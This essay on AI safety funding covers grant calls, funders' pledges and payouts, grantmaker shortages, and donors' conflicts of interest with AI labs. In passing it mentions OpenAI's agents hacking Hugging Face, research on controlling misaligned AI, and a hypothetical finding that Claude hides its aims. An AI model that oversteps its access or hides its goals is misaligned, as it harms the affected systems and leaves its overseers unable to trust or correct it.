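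Few large foundations put all their money into the cause that scores highest, because their donors care about several problems and the best grants in any one field run out. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, describes AI safety as one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports.

### One grant call from application to award

The Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

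UK AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and theory of change (how the research would lead to safer AI). Expert reviewers examined the full proposals in depth, a moderation board also considered them, and 60 won awards. By then new backers had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

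The winners come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both using ordinary language that people can inspect. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Such work needs few chips, so it suits a funder without a data center.

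Sixty awards from more than 800 applications is a success rate of just under 7.5 percent. A rate this low doesn't necessarily mean a severe shortage of money, because it depends on how many people apply as well as on how many good projects go unfunded. Suppose two funds each support 60 of 800 applications, but reviewers at the first wanted to support another 300 and reviewers at the second only another ten. Extra money would achieve much more at the first fund, even though the success rates are identical.

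The later stage of the Alignment Project gives a better idea of how short of money the fund was. About 59 percent of the shortlisted proposals won awards. If the fund spends all £27 million on the 60 winners, the average grant is £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that rate would have cost about £18 million more. Some of those 41 presumably failed on quality. OpenAI said its contribution increased the number of vetted, high-quality projects that the fund could support in that round, which suggests that money, and not only quality, limited the number of awards. OpenAI's share pays for about 12 projects at the average grant. So the call probably was short of money, but by millions of pounds rather than the hundreds of millions that 740 rejections might suggest.

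Comparisons with other funders also show that an approval rate is a poor measure of how short of money a funder is. FWF, the Austrian Science Fund, approved 108 of 407 applications in one 2026 round, or 27 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a blogger's grant program that covers many causes, reports 42 awards from 654 applications, or 6 percent. The program turned down some good ideas for lack of money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough or had a conflict of interest. A larger budget would not have fixed the last two problems. To measure a shortage of money directly, a funder could publish how many rejected proposals scored as well as the weakest one it funded.

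The Alignment Project is also small compared with the labs. Its £27 million (about $36 million) would pay for roughly nine days of the compute that Anthropic's safety research seems to use.

### Promises, commitments and payments

Funders' announcements mix intentions, formal commitments and money that has reached a bank account. The table separates them as far as the figures allow.

| Funder | What it has promised or committed | What it has paid |
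|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million committed in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | No separate figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million recommended in 2025 | $6.2 million when it announced the round |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1 billion of grants approved in eight months of 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price | No timetable or recipients yet |

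Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have grown about sixfold in two years. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and the training of new people, so not all of the money is for alignment. However, the largest grant, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire budget.

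When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 round, $18.5 million of the total had not yet been distributed. Another $9.7 million depended on other donors, because the fund had promised to match what they gave. METR's recommendation of $548,000 included a $428,000 matching pledge, so METR would have received $120,000 if nobody else had donated. About 86 percent of the year's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Tallinn's giving also varies from year to year. The round totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024.

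The OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth than either but has only recently begun to spend it. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 percent of that value. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations in the United States, so almost nothing can have gone to alignment. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Don Howard, who runs a California foundation, called the community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits."

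The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it doesn't face the rule that generally requires American private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be over $8 billion. Most of its wealth is stock in OpenAI, which hasn't yet listed its shares, and the foundation can't pay researchers with that stock.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation would grant $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved that much in eight months, according to 凤凰网. The money covers disease research, jobs and communities as well as AI risk. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's AI resilience work, describes more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalizing. Model safety, which includes alignment, is one of four areas in that program,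 alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) puts the foundation's spending on open datasets for medical research at more than $125 million, nearly four times that amount.

### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their stock at $99 billion in October, using the latest private share price, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. A month later, at the company's listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Its value had risen by more than $30 billion before anyone had given anything, and it would drop if the shares fell.

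*Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that the founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may well keep their word, but an alignment group can't hire anyone based on a promise that doesn't mention alignment. *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity—Roughly $113 Billion—to Charity* (Focal News, 2026) describes AI safety groups as unsure what to expect.

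If the founders gave away 5 percent of the pledged $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to alignment, the field would get $560 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also commits 5 percent of its own shares to a new fund and lets its board add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half. Faisal values the initial stake at $74 billion. Anthropic's main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company says it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because that work also has commercial value, so the fund may do little for alignment.

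### Why money is slow to move

A foundation may hold money that it isn't free to move to another cause. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Someone who gave to reduce the suffering of farm animals hasn't agreed to pay for alignment, even if the foundation's staff now think alignment is more urgent. The staff can try to persuade the donor, but if they moved the money without the donor's agreement, other donors would stop trusting them.

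Grants that run for several years tie up future budgets. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Suppose a foundation spends $300 million a year on three-year grants, and a third of them end each year. It can redirect only $100 million in the first year without breaking commitments, and it can't redirect the full $300 million until the third year. Shorter grants would give the foundation more flexibility, but the groups it funds would find it harder to recruit people who want job security.

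Public science agencies have even less freedom, because their money follows the state budget. The Research Council of Finland's *Funding for excellent research in 2026* describes a budget proposal that would give the council more than €600 million for research, an increase linked to a multi-year plan. The council's board settled the main lines of its 2026 funding on 10 October 2025. An AI incident that convinced everyone in November that alignment was urgent would have come after the council had made most of its plans. Alignment researchers could still have applied to general calls, in competition with every other science. By contrast, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an AI safety institute.

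The Alignment Project avoided some of this delay by pooling money. UK AISI added £12 million from new partners between the launch and the first awards without waiting for another national budget. Other governments could use the same arrangement to move faster, though it makes a public program partly dependent on private backers.

Moving money also hurts the groups that lose it. A university group may have used a grant to take on doctoral students who need three or four years to finish. If the funder stops paying after one year, the students lose their income and the funder loses the results it has partly paid for. The harm is greater when one funder dominates a field. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the main AI safety funders will give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with more than half coming from Coefficient Giving, so a group that Coefficient Giving dropped would have trouble replacing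 the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are partly meant to reduce this dependence by bringing in other donors.

Uncertainty about results also makes funders cautious. An alignment theorist may work for three years before anyone can tell whether the idea was any good, whereas a charity that distributes mosquito nets can count them. Funders therefore rely heavily on the judgment of the few people who assess grants.

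### The call that Coefficient Giving closed

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI team argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the foundation has too few staff to assess grants for the money it has available. The team estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

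Coefficient Giving's team had been shifting from assessing applications to creating organizations it thought should exist, such as specialized auditors or a credible scorecard for AI companies. Staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new group start. This takes far more time per dollar than assessing applications, so the team closed one of its open calls for proposals and moved those hours to the new work. The change hurt researchers with ideas the team hadn't thought of, who are hard to count because they never applied.

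Coefficient Giving has expanded its AI work without shrinking other causes, since its spending on global health, farm animals and biosecurity is also rising this year. A foundation with a growing budget can avoid the trade-offs between projects that a lab with a fixed number of chips faces.

A commenter named Scott doubted that staff were the bottleneck. He named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that either this method works and Coefficient Giving could copy it, or it does harm and the fund should stop using it.

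Coefficient Giving's team replied that a good group might still lack money for several reasons. It might want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one, its use for more money might fall below the foundation's standard, or it might be waiting for staff to look at its request. The team added that the new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and founding new groups, which temporary evaluators can't do well.

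Both arguments seem partly right. Temporary evaluators could probably handle more of the renewals, freeing permanent staff to start organizations. Coefficient Giving has also found that some of the delay came from its procedures. After a project to speed up its decisions that spring, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The foundation committed $352 million in August, evidently without waiting for a much larger staff, though it still calls staff time its main constraint.

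Another commenter said the foundation's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and wanted the foundation to reflect publicly on what went wrong before recruiting more talent. This criticism matters more now, because a foundation that approves grants in 12 days has less time to hear from people who disagree, although a second reviewer might not have predicted what OpenAI would become.

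The shortage of grantmakers could soon get worse. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). If a tenth of that went to AI safety, and each new grantmaker directed $30 million to $100 million, the field would need 40 to 130 more grantmakers. The funders in the bulletin have about 110 staff in total. Berger's projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic did so in November, while OpenAI has filed confidentially but not set a date. Coefficient Giving wants to help good organizations grow before the money arrives, because they need time to hire and plan however much they receive.

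### When funders own part of a lab

Much of this new money would come from people whose fortunes depend on the companies that alignment researchers study. Stan gives the example of Redwood, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and depends on Coefficient Giving for much of its budget. Stan argues that as more philanthropic money comes from AI stock, independent scrutiny of the labs will depend on the labs' valuations.

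Suppose a nonprofit funded by Anthropic's founders finds that Claude hides its aims, and Anthropic's shares fall by 10 percent. The founders' pledged stock would lose about $11 billion in value. The founders might gladly publish the result and never complain to the nonprofit. But its director knows that next year's budget depends on them, and could choose, without being pressured, to study an older model or a rival's instead. This bias is hard to detect because it affects which questions researchers ask, while the answers they publish may all be honest.

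Owning shares in an AI company can also make a donor more willing to fund scrutiny of its competitors. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic, for example, has a financial reason to pay for research that exposes faults in OpenAI's models. Even if the research is excellent, the public would learn more about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

Conflicts of this kind date back to at least 2021, when Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round and Moskovitz took part. Two of the field's main funders thus helped start a company that their grantees now evaluate. Both have funded some work that doesn't suit Anthropic. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2 million for AI Futures Project, whose proposals would cut capability research at every frontier lab to 5 percent of compute. That is some evidence against a strong bias, though it doesn't show what the fund would do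 if a grantee threatened Anthropic in particular.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety, but nearly all of the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and its board overlaps with the company's. Inside Philanthropy calls it unusual for a charity to steer a company through a share listing. A critical report from one of its own grantees would be especially financially costly for the foundation in the months before a listing.

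Labs that fund research directly may also steer it towards work they can use. One grant from the Alignment Project, which is backed by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford in developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. They will also test whether changing part of the model makes training faster and improves performance. The work may well help alignment, but it could also help the three companies build stronger models.

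### Safeguards for researchers and donors

The simplest protection is to let someone other than the funder choose the grants. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence the Alignment Project's selection process, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. This prevents OpenAI from vetoing a project it dislikes. OpenAI still has influence because it can stop paying, which would take away about a fifth of the fund's money.

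The people who guide a fund can have conflicts of interest too. The Alignment Project's expert advisers include Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and Bengio, whose nonprofit won one of the grants. Alignment is a small field, so a fund that excluded everyone with a connection would lose many of its best judges. It can instead ask advisers to stay out of particular decisions and publish when they do. Publishing a breakdown of recommendations, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, also helps. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were on the main track in a year when the fund recommended $1.6 million for their institute, but the breakdown shows that only $46,000 of it came from that track.

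A safety fund's outside administrator may not last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million, and the independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. In June 2025 the institute announced it was winding down, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association.

Contracts can protect researchers' independence after they receive funding. When OpenAI gave $2 million for research on AI and children in November, the teams kept control of their conclusions and the right to publish negative or inconclusive findings (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026)). Alignment grants could include the same terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for outside assessors who work inside the company, covering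 conflict disclosure, cool-off periods and publication. A cool-off period discourages assessors from going easy on a company because they hope to work there soon afterwards.

The strongest safeguard is for donors with lab shares to give them irrevocably to an independent foundation that then sells them. The foundation's budget would no longer fall when a grantee published bad news about the lab. Anthropic, by contrast, wholly owns its fund and chose that form so that it could adjust how it gives. The company therefore controls both the shares and the grants.

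Selling the Anthropic stock that the founders have pledged would take years. The stock is about 7 percent of the company and is worth $112 billion, more than the record $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. A foundation that sold it all at once would drive down the price and have less to give away. It could instead sell a fixed amount each quarter, on a schedule set in advance so that nobody could time a sale around a grantee's report. The founders would still control the company through their special share.
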